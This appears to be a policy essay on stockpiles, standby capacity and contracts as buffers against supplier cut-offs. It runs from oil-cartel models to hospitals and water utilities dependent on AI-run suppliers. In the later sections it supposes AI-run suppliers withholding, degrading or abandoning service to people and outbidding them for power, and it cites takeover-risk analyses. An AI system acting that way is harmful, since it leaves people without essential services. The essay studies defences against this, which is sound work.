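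The supplier also has to know how large the stock is. If it believes the buyer has 30 days of cover when it really has 60, it will start withholding. By day 30 it has lost €60 million, but it carries on because losing another €60 million would still win it the €100 million concession. A buyer therefore has good reason to publish the size of its stock if it is large and reason to keep quiet if it is small, though suppliers may infer from its silence that the stock is small.

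Relying on a stock alone to deter a supplier is expensive. If each day's deliveries sell for €10 million, of which €2 million is the supplier's profit, a 50-day stock costs €500 million, five times the €100 million concession it prevents. The buyer still owns the goods, so the yearly cost is mainly interest and storage. At 5 per cent, the interest is €25 million a year, which is worth paying if the supplier would otherwise demand such a concession at least once every four years. It may be worth paying even if the threat is rarer, when a cut-off would also harm patients or stop a power grid.

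### Stockpiling against a cartel

In *Stockpiling Strategies and Cartel Prices*, Nichols and Zeckhauser (1977) studied a cartel, a group of producers acting as one seller, that keeps its price high and sells less. This is a milder kind of withholding than an embargo, which is equivalent to an infinite price.

The simplest model has one cartel, one buying country and two periods. Production and storage cost nothing, and both sides plan ahead. In the first period the cartel sets a price, consumers buy what they want at that price, and their government decides how much more to buy for storage. In the second period the cartel sets a new price and the government sells its stock.

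If consumers buy 100 − p units at a price of p, the cartel earns most by charging 50 in both periods when nobody stores anything. If the government has stored S units, the cartel's second-period revenue is p × (100 − p − S), which is highest at

**p = (100 − S) ÷ 2**

Every two units stored therefore lower the second-period price by one. At an interest rate of 5 per cent per period, the government does best by storing 27.6 units. The cartel anticipates these purchases and charges 51.7 in the first period and 36.2 in the second.

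The government buys at the high price and sells at the low one, losing about 430 before interest. Consumers gain about 700 over the two periods, so the country benefits overall. A private trader would bear the loss without receiving the consumers' gain, so the government has to do the buying. After allowing for interest, the country's benefit from the good rises by 7.7 per cent. The cartel's revenue also rises, by 6.0 per cent, because it sells the stored units early and at the high price.

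Over 20 periods the buying country gains 48.5 per cent and the cartel 13.9 per cent. If trade continues for ever, the government need not release the stock, because the threat of a release holds the price down. But the stock must be more than 60 times what consumers would buy per period at the cartel's original price. With production and storage costs based on 1970s oil estimates, the best stock is much smaller and the price settles at about half its original level.

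These gains depend on neither side being able to commit in advance. If the cartel can, it will threaten to sell nothing in the second period unless the government first buys a large stock at a high price. By Nichols and Zeckhauser's formulas, the cartel in this example would charge about 66, and the buying country would keep less than half the benefit it would have had if storage were impossible. If instead the buyer can commit to buying a large stock only at a low price, it receives the entire gain.

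When several countries buy a good, they store less of it than a single buying country would, because a lower price helps them all. In the model, two equal countries that act separately hold less than 60 per cent of the stock that a single country would. When some countries form an alliance to store the good, those that stay out gain proportionately more than the members. Private firms also store too little if a larger stock makes an embargo less likely, because each firm's stock then protects its competitors too.

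The model also assumes that the cartel can produce as much as it likes. If the good is scarce, as oil and metals may be, being able to store it can hurt the buyer. In one example, total supply is 3 per cent more than consumers would use in a single period if the good were free. The cartel knows the government will store some anyway, so it raises its first price from 50 to about 57, and the country's benefit falls by about 7 per cent.

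### Bargaining with a reserve in hand

Crawford, Sobel and Takahashi (1984), in *Bargaining, Strategic Reserves, and International Trade in Exhaustible Resources*, start from the observation that exporters and large importers often negotiate a price, and that no court can hold a foreign government to a long-term contract. In their model, an importer's ability to withstand an embargo affects the price it pays. They work out the best reserve policy only for a leading special case, so their solution is not a general rule for how much to store.

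Under such conditions, a reserve can pay for itself even if no embargo ever happens. For example, suppose a barrel of oil is worth $100 to the importer and $20 to the exporter if it stays unsold, and the two split the gain from trade equally. Without a reserve, they agree on a price of $60. If a reserve gives the importer $30 of the $100 benefit while talks are stalled, a deal adds only $50, of which each side gets $25, and the price drops to $45.

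The importer can't safely trade its reserve for a promise of cheap oil, because once the reserve is gone, the exporter can ask for $60 again and the importer can't enforce the promise.

Short contracts have drawbacks even when both sides keep them. Clifford and Crawford (1987), in *Short-Term Contracting and Strategic Oil Reserves*, modelled two countries that have perfect foresight but can't commit to anything beyond the current contract. The countries find it harder to even out consumption over time and tend to extract oil more slowly than under efficient long-term contracts.

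*Embargo Threats and the Management of Emergency Reserves* (Bergstrom, Loury and Persson, 1985) examines how a buyer manages its stock under the threat of an embargo. This matters as well as how much the buyer holds. In the example with the €100 million concession, a 40-day stock is too small to deter the supplier. If the buyer rations from the first day and cuts its shortfall by a quarter, the same stock lasts 53 days, just long enough to make withholding unprofitable, but the supplier is deterred only if it believes that the rationing will hold.

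### A reserve large enough to punish OPEC

A buyer can also use its stock to retaliate against a supplier that withholds. *The U.S. Strategic Petroleum Reserve and Cartel Deterrence* (Ahn, 2007) models this as a choice that both sides face every year. OPEC, the cartel of oil-exporting countries, can cut output to raise the price, and the United States can release oil to lower it. OPEC keeps producing normally if the extra profit from a cut is smaller than what it loses when the United States retaliates. The reserve must also be large enough that OPEC would rather accept its punishment than hold out until the reserve is empty, after which it could restrict output forever.

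Ahn's main estimate of the required reserve is 505 days of total US oil consumption, while the actual reserve held a little over 30 days' worth. The required size depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Days of consumption needed |
|---|---|
| None | 505 |
| Withholding costs OPEC seven times as much | 338 |
| Oil provides 10% of OPEC countries' income instead of 43% | 365 |
| Only producers with half of OPEC's output take part | 394 |
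| Advanced economies hold a joint reserve | 409 |
| Other producers and consumers respond less to price | 688 |
| The world economy does not grow | 753 |

The weakest number is the cost to OPEC of cutting output, which Ahn chose for illustration without precise data. The model also doesn't limit how fast the reserve can be released, so the United States can release all of it in one year. In a simulation using the main assumptions, punishment takes only slightly longer than a year. Releasing 505 days of consumption in that time would mean well over 20 million barrels a day, at least five times the real reserve's stated maximum.

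The drawdown rate also weakens the more optimistic argument in Oil & Gas Journal's *Strategic Stocks Weaken Threat of Oil Export Cuts* that the US reserve could replace the exports of Venezuela, Iran or both for longer than those countries could manage without the revenue. At the time, Venezuela exported 2 million barrels a day and Iran 2.7 million. Both depended on oil income, so their daily loss would have been high, but their combined exports of 4.7 million barrels a day exceeded the reserve's stated maximum of 4.4 million. The 1.41 million barrels a day released in the record week of 2026 would not have replaced even Venezuela's exports.

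The historical record doesn't show whether reserves deter embargoes. A RAND study, written when the United States imported more than half its oil, found no evidence that exporters had achieved key political goals through embargoes or threats of them. Reserves may have helped, but exporters also have less to gain from an embargo when buyers can get oil from others on a world market. Rare earth buyers can't rely on other suppliers in the same way, because most of the alternatives to China don't exist yet.

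### How standby capacity removes the prize

In the example, the supplier withholds because it expects the buyer's stock to run out. If the buyer has a 30-day stock and a standby plant that can replace all the missing deliveries from day 20, the stock never runs out. The supplier would lose €2 million a day and gain nothing. With the plant, a 30-day stock is enough to deter the supplier, whereas without it the buyer would need a stock of more than 50 days.

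If the plant replaces only half the missing deliveries, the ten days of cover left on day 20 last another 20 days. The stock runs out on day 40, by which time the supplier has lost €80 million, so withholding still pays. A slightly larger stock of just over 35 days of cover, combined with the same half-sized plant, lets the buyer hold out for more than 50 days, long enough that withholding no longer pays.

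The supplier must also expect the plant to start on time, and the plant must not depend on that supplier for materials. Regular production at home can help with the first condition. Arad and Hillman's *Embargo Threat, Learning and Departure from Comparative Advantage* examines a country that faces a possible embargo and can lower its future production costs through practice. Such a country may have reason to make some of the good itself in normal years, even though imports are cheaper.

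### When withholding costs the supplier almost nothing

Deterring a supplier takes a larger stock when its daily loss is smaller. If the supplier loses €100,000 a day instead of €2 million, it can wait 1,000 days for a concession worth €100 million before its losses exceed the gain. If it loses nothing, no stock is large enough. In Ahn's model too, deterrence fails unless withholding costs the supplier something beyond the lost sales.

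Oil exporters may lose little by withholding supply, because oil they don't sell today stays in the ground and they can sell it later. The economist Konrad found that export embargoes against autocratic governments have close to no effect where financial markets work well. The effect is larger for a ruler who fears losing power and could have moved the oil money to a safe haven abroad. A manufacturer with a long waiting list may also lose little, since it can sell the withheld goods to someone else.

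Cheap but essential parts create the same problem. If a car needs $15 worth of simple chips, a supplier that cuts off a factory making 1,000 cars a day loses at most $15,000 a day in sales. It would be willing to withhold the chips for almost two years to win a concession worth $10 million. The carmaker could cover that period with a stock costing $10 million, provided the chips don't become obsolete first. For an expensive input, a two-year stock usually costs too much.

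When a supplier loses nothing by withholding, standby capacity still keeps the service running but no longer deters the supplier from cutting it off. The supplier can't win a concession, but it also has no losses that would push it to resume deliveries. The cut-off may never end, so the buyer has to plan for a replacement that can run for as long as people need the service.

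## Buffers for human-run services that depend on AI-run suppliers

No economy yet relies on AI-run suppliers, and people still earn and spend most of the money. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and the share that pays for labour has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century, according to figures that Kulveit and colleagues cite. In the hypothetical case considered here, a hospital, bank or water utility still run by people buys its chemicals, spare parts and software from AI-run suppliers, which then stop providing what it needs. Whether a buffer would help depends on how the suppliers stop.

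### Refusal, poor supply and being outbid

An open refusal by a supplier is the easiest case to prepare for, because the buyer knows about it from the first day and can immediately start rationing and call up a standby plant. Customers who lost Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 could see that it was gone and return to an older model, though the cause was a government order and not a decision by any AI system.

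A supplier could also keep delivering, but late, at a higher price or in worse quality. Suppose a utility uses 100 units of a chemical a day, has 3,000 in store, and receives only 90 a day. The stock could fill the gap for 300 days. But if the utility's rules release the reserve only when deliveries fall below 80 units a day, staff will be 10 units short every day while the reserve goes unused. A better rule would release the reserve once the total shortfall reaches a set amount, such as 500 units. That would take 50 days at this shortfall and five days in a complete cut-off.

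Buyers need to check for poor quality by testing each delivery, or by asking a model questions whose correct answers they already know. A stock gives only brief relief from a higher price, since the buyer has to pay that price to refill it. Managers may never learn whether the supplier is withholding on purpose or has ordinary production problems. They can use a buffer without knowing, but they would need to know before they start negotiating.

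Human-run services can lose access to supplies even when no supplier refuses to sell to them. Kulveit and colleagues describe a case in which AI-run firms outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and manufacturers switch to making what those firms want to buy. Suppose a chemical maker can use the same electricity to make either a tonne of chlorine, which a waterworks buys for €400, or a tonne of coolant, which data centres buy for €700. The waterworks would have to offer more than €700 to get its chlorine, and it would have no reason to expect the price to fall. A stockpile would delay the problem by a few months. To solve it, people would need enough income to outbid the other buyers, or production capacity with its own secure supply of energy and materials.

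Local electricity grids already offer a partial parallel, although people made all the decisions involved. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) describes a case in West London, where data centres helped to use up the grid's spare capacity. From 2022, some housing developers there heard they might have to wait until 2037 for a connection. Data centres weren't the only cause, and the grid operator allocated capacity to whoever applied first rather than to the highest bidder. But the homes still had to wait, and developers couldn't have prevented this by keeping a stockpile.

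Data centres' share of Irish electricity demand rose from 5 per cent in 2015 to 22 per cent in 2024. Ireland now requires each new data centre to provide generation or storage to match the maximum power it asks to draw from the grid, along with additional renewable supply. A similar duty on new buyers could protect other scarce inputs, as long as a government can enforce it.

Kulveit and colleagues also expect thinking to become cheap in such an economy, while goods that need a lot of energy or land become expensive. A hospital might then have all the diagnostic advice it could use but struggle to pay for heating. If its managers had prepared only for the loss of AI services, their buffers would not help with heating.

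### What a service can put in store

A service can stockpile fuel, spare parts, medicines and copies of records, but not work that can't be done until the need arises. Examples include diagnosing an illness, repairing a new software fault and designing a part for a new machine.

Some knowledge can be stored but can lose value without updates. A hospital can keep treatment guidelines, and a waterworks can keep drawings of its pumps and the last working version of its control program. The program will still run, but nobody will fix security flaws that hackers discover after the cut-off, so the utility may have to disconnect it from the internet.

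Storing records costs little, but it is easy to do badly. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how to interrupt AI systems, recommends keeping offline copies that no AI agent can change or delete, and regularly testing whether staff can restore them. It also proposes that individuals have a right to keep usable copies of their own medical and financial records.

For work that can't be stored, a service needs standby capacity.

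| Standby capacity | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A second AI supplier | A contract, and software that works with both suppliers | May stop for the same reason as the first |
| An open-weight model on the user's own computers | Stored parameters, chips, power and technicians | The model and the chips age |
| Practised staff | Manual controls and regular work without AI | Slower, and skills fade |

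Running a model costs far more than storing it. The Chinese model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single hard disk. But Woodward and Rogoyski report that its developer recommends running it on 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips used for AI. At an assumed $30,000 each, 64 chips alone would cost about $1.9 million. A waterworks is unlikely to pay that much for a fallback, though it could share one with other utilities or use a smaller model for routine tasks.

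Practised staff also strengthen a buyer's position before anything goes wrong. Perez compares AI users with airlines, which can challenge aircraft manufacturers because they employ engineers who maintain the planes and study flight data. A hospital that rents an AI model can't inspect it and has to rely largely on what the developer says about it.

### A water utility loses four inputs

Suppose a water utility loses four inputs on the same day: grid power, deliveries of chemicals, deliveries of pump parts, and the AI-run service that adjusts its pumps, valves and chemical doses. Its only electricity now comes from its own generators.

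| Input | Time to survive (days) | Time to recover (days) | Gap (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment chemicals | 30 | 20 | none |
| Backup power | 5 | 14 | 9 |
| Pump parts | 120 | 180 | 60 |
| AI-run control service | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Pump parts have by far the largest gap, but that gap doesn't matter until day 120. Losing the control service stops the plant at once, and the generators would run out of fuel after five days of use. Managers who addressed the largest gap first would therefore start with the least urgent one.

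Closing one gap can also expose another. If nobody can run the plant by hand, it stands idle for ten days and burns no generator fuel. When the controls return on day 10, its five days of fuel last until replacement power arrives on day 14. If trained staff keep the plant running from the start, the fuel runs out on day 5 and the plant stops for nine days. Training alone shortens the early stoppage by one day.

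The next table assumes that the plant uses fuel and wears out parts only while it runs.

| What the utility has arranged | When the plant is stopped | Days stopped out of 180 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | Days 0–10 and 130–180 | 60 |
| Staff who can run it by hand | Days 5–14 and 129–180 | 60 |
| Such staff and fuel for 14 days | Days 120–180 | 60 |
| Such staff, the fuel and parts for 180 days | Never | 0 |

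The total stays at 60 days without water until the utility addresses its shortage of parts, because it has only enough for 120 days of pumping. Staff and fuel are still worth having because they postpone the stoppage from the first week to the fifth month, giving managers time to look for parts. An official who counted only the days without water would miss this benefit.

Each gap needs a different remedy. If manual operation takes four people on each of three daily shifts, ten days require 120 individual shifts. If each operator can work seven of them, the utility needs 18 trained people. It should start with more if replacements take long to train, because skill fades in the meantime. The generators need nine more days of fuel, or 45,000 litres if they burn 5,000 a day. For the pumps, the utility can buy another 60 days' worth of parts, or pay a workshop to keep the drawings and tools needed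 to deliver new parts within 120 days.

### Two suppliers, a stored model and a promise of access

Two recent proposals address parts of this problem, although neither was written for a world of AI-run suppliers. Woodward and Rogoyski consider countries that depend on American and Chinese AI companies, which people still run. They want important organisations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably under different governments, and to keep an open-weight model as a fallback, ideally in domestic data centres. They also want contracts to provide for notice and a transition period where the supplier will agree.

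They also recommend storing the model's parameters locally, with enough computing power to run it, because a government or company can close a download site or hosting service as easily as it can withdraw a rented model. For work critical to security, staff should regularly practise switching to the fallback. In a June 2026 memorandum, the US president similarly told national-security agencies to use models from a range of suppliers and keep operational control of their systems.

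Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that national computing infrastructure for government and essential services would cost tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting an open-weight model to a national language or a priority field would cost less than $10 million, and testing models and training people to run them would cost tens of millions a year. They describe these figures as rough orders of magnitude.

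Governments would also negotiate guarantees of access, as they do for energy and defence supplies. The country where the models are made would publish its criteria for restricting them, consult its allies beforehand, exempt some allied users and offer a remedy if it broke the agreement. A dependent country has leverage if it supplies an essential input, as the Netherlands does with ASML's chipmaking machines. But no court can make a foreign government keep such a promise, so a guarantee is a poor substitute for a fallback that the dependent country controls.

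A tested second control service could reduce the water utility's ten-day wait to a few hours. It would not help with chemicals, fuel or pump parts, which make up most of what the utility has to prepare for.

### A duty to keep a minimum service going

Perez proposes a resilience mandate that covers the whole service. Hospitals, banks and utilities would owe the people they serve a defined minimum level of service when AI systems are interrupted. A hospital would have to be able to sort patients by urgency, a bank to authorise payments and a utility to maintain water supplies. Separate rules for each sector would set the minimum, and the supervising authority would need a plan to do its own work without AI.

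Perez finds no such duty in existing law. The American rules he cites for health data, electricity and banking require plans for emergencies and recovery, but none requires an organisation to be able to deliver its service without AI. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would have the Secretary of Homeland Security consider requiring operators to switch to a backup system or an earlier version. The EU's AI Act mentions backup plans only as an option for providers. The impact tolerances that British regulators require of banks come closer to such a duty than Perez acknowledges, but they don't apply to hospitals or waterworks.

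A defined minimum makes existing stocks last longer. Suppose the water utility normally supplies 150 litres per person a day and the legal minimum is 50. If it cuts supply to the minimum and its use of materials falls in proportion, the chemicals last 90 days instead of 30, the fuel 15 instead of 5 and the pump parts 360 instead of 120. All three outlast the wait for replacements, and only the control service still needs a fallback. In practice the saving would be smaller, because pipes leak and the utility has to keep enough pressure for firefighting. The utility would also have to start rationing on the first day.

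Perez would also require equipment controlled by an AI agent to have a clearly marked manual control that anyone present can use to stop it safely. His own research shows that a control alone isn't enough. In February 2026, a man's clothing caught in an escalator at a station near Boston. The stop button was marked, but riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit worker stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later. A waterworks with manual valves likewise needs people who will recognise an emergency and know they are expected to act.

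The duty would also help when people are the ones who want to shut an AI system down. A regulator who discovers a dangerous fault will find it hard to order a shutdown if patients would die without the system. If a hospital can provide a minimum service without it for two weeks, the regulator has two weeks to have the fault repaired.

### When the standby plant needs the same suppliers

A standby plant may depend on AI-run suppliers too. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an analysis of possible paths to catastrophe and safeguards against them, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn that recovery arrangements may rely on the infrastructure they are supposed to replace.

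In the water example, the chemical supply looked safe because a replacement plant could start on day 20. If that plant needs filters from an AI-run supplier and has only 15 days' worth, it stops on day 35. The utility still has its ten-day margin of chemicals in its own store, but that only delays the shortage until day 45.

Managers can trace such dependencies on paper from supplier to supplier, but they will miss some. They would find more through an exercise in which the utility and its standby plant both disconnect every AI-run service for a week. The exercise would not reveal shortages of materials that take longer than a week to run out, so staff would have to check those stocks separately.

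A standby plant doesn't have to make its own inputs if it stocks enough of each to last until someone else can supply it. But somewhere in the supply chain there has to be a producer that can continue without AI-run suppliers. There may be no such producer for advanced chips. If so, the utility would be better off with older controls that don't need them, even if those controls waste some electricity and chemicals.

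### Ageing models and chips

A stored model has no information about what happened after its training ended, which matters more for some work than for other work. The chemistry of drinking water hardly changes, so a five-year-old model could still give useful advice on chlorine doses. It would be less help to a hospital facing a new disease. Computer security changes faster still, and a defender with an old model could quickly fall behind. Woodward and Rogoyski cite British government tests in which the best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best one eighteen months before.

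Replacing an old model gets cheaper over time. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, better methods alone halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 could be reproduced for less than ten million in 2026. Countries therefore have good reason to renew their fallback model regularly while supplies are normal. During a cut-off, the lower cost helps only if the country already has the chips and specialists.

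Marciniak notes that AI accelerators lose their value quickly as more efficient ones replace them, but a chip that is too slow to compete can still run the model its owner bought it for. Hardware failure is a more serious limit. Suppose a service needs 64 accelerators and has 80. If 5 per cent of the working ones fail each year, about 65 are left after four years and 62 after five. An open-weight model on owned hardware therefore provides standby capacity for only a limited time. Using the chips for ordinary work and replacing them in turn would maintain the reserve until a cut-off begins, but would also wear them out faster.

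### If all the suppliers stop together

A second supplier is little help if it stops at the same time as the first. Suppose each of two suppliers has a 2 per cent chance of stopping in any year. If the causes are unrelated, the chance that both stop in the same year is 0.04 per cent. If half of each supplier's risk comes from a cause that would stop both, the chance rises to about 1 per cent, 25 times as high.

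AI-run suppliers could plausibly fail together for the same reason, because many firms might use the same few models. All 50 top-ranked general-purpose models already come from the United States or China, according to an index that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. An update that made one model unreliable could disrupt a chemical maker, its haulier and the firm that repairs its pumps on the same afternoon. Open-weight fallbacks don't remove this risk if every firm's fallback uses the same model.

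Open-weight models may also become harder to obtain. In July 2026, after reports that the US government was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, an association writing for 179 founders and companies urged officials to keep them available. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia and others published a statement in favour of open models. A user who has already lawfully downloaded a model is less exposed to such limits than one who plans to download it in an emergency.

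Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish a shared weakness that stops several services at once from a failure that spreads from one service to another. Stocks are good at slowing the spread. If a power failure stops a chemical plant, a waterworks with 30 days of chemicals can keep running while engineers restore the power, so the failure doesn't reach the water supply. If all the services the waterworks depends on stop at once and stay stopped, the same stock only delays its shutdown.

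In the water example, the chemicals would then run out on day 30, or on day 90 if the utility provided only a minimum service, with no replacement expected. After that, the utility would need a supplier that people could run without AI. A country could keep a few such plants for essential goods like chlorine, basic medicines, fuel and food. It couldn't do so for every product, so the government would have to choose which services to protect and accept that others would shrink or stop.

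### Who can afford to keep a buffer

Competition may push out the firms that pay for buffers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that companies that refuse to let AI guide their decisions will fall behind rivals that allow it. Each gain in efficiency makes the whole economy more dependent on AI, people lose the skills they would need to take over again, and switching the systems off becomes increasingly expensive. Kulveit and colleagues add that the loss of skill may begin before AI can do the work, because neither firms nor students want to invest in skills they expect AI to replace.

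Both works argue about what may happen, and neither measures how quickly it would. Their arguments assume that AI makes better or cheaper decisions even after the cost of occasional failures, which will be true in some industries but not others. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that many organisations already use several AI suppliers because prices and quality change so often. These organisations gain that buffer as a by-product of looking for a good deal.

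Competitive pressure differs between services. A water utility usually has no competitors, so a regulator can let it spend more on spare parts and charge customers for them. But if stocks and trained staff add 3 per cent to a food manufacturer's costs, shops may buy from a rival that has neither, and they won't notice the difference until a crisis.

If the law requires every firm in an industry to keep a buffer, rivals can't gain an advantage by going without one. Switzerland does this with its compulsory stocks. A duty to keep trained staff would be harder to apply to foreign producers, because border officials can measure imported goods but can't check whether a foreign factory could run without AI. Governments might have to pay domestic firms to keep trained staff, as the EU pays vaccine makers to keep plants available.

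Timing matters more here than in the Swiss case. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right that dependence reinforces itself, the duty gets more expensive each year a government waits. Keeping manual procedures in practice takes a hospital some working hours, but ten years after the last nurse who knew them has left, the hospital would have to reinvent them and teach them again.

### Suppliers that need no human customers

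A stockpile deters a supplier from withholding goods only if the supplier would lose something by withholding them. An AI-run firm that sold almost everything to other AI-run firms might lose very little by cutting off its last human customers.

Even the prospect of losing income may not be enough to prevent a cutoff. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that American AI companies earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, which gives them a reason to keep serving foreign customers. But in June 2026 the US government, which was not itself losing sales, overrode that interest with an export order.

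The water utility's trained staff can run the plant even if their presence doesn't deter the supplier from stopping service. A supplier with no interest in human customers may have nothing to demand from them, so it may stop because the business isn't worthwhile, rather than to win a concession. The utility would then not face blackmail, but it would also have no one to negotiate with.

An indifferent supplier may still compete with a replacement plant for inputs, which is the harder problem. A human-run chlorine plant uses a lot of electricity, and AI-run firms might offer the power company several times what the plant can pay. Buffers then have to include legal protections, such as a guaranteed share of the grid's output for essential services, or a rule like Ireland's that makes large new users provide their own power.

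Such rights depend on a government that still has the power and the motive to enforce them. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the motive would last if states drew most of their taxes from AI profits instead of people's wages. They argue that governments have served citizens partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If that need disappeared, a utility could lose the electricity it needs even with its staff, spare parts and standby plant ready.
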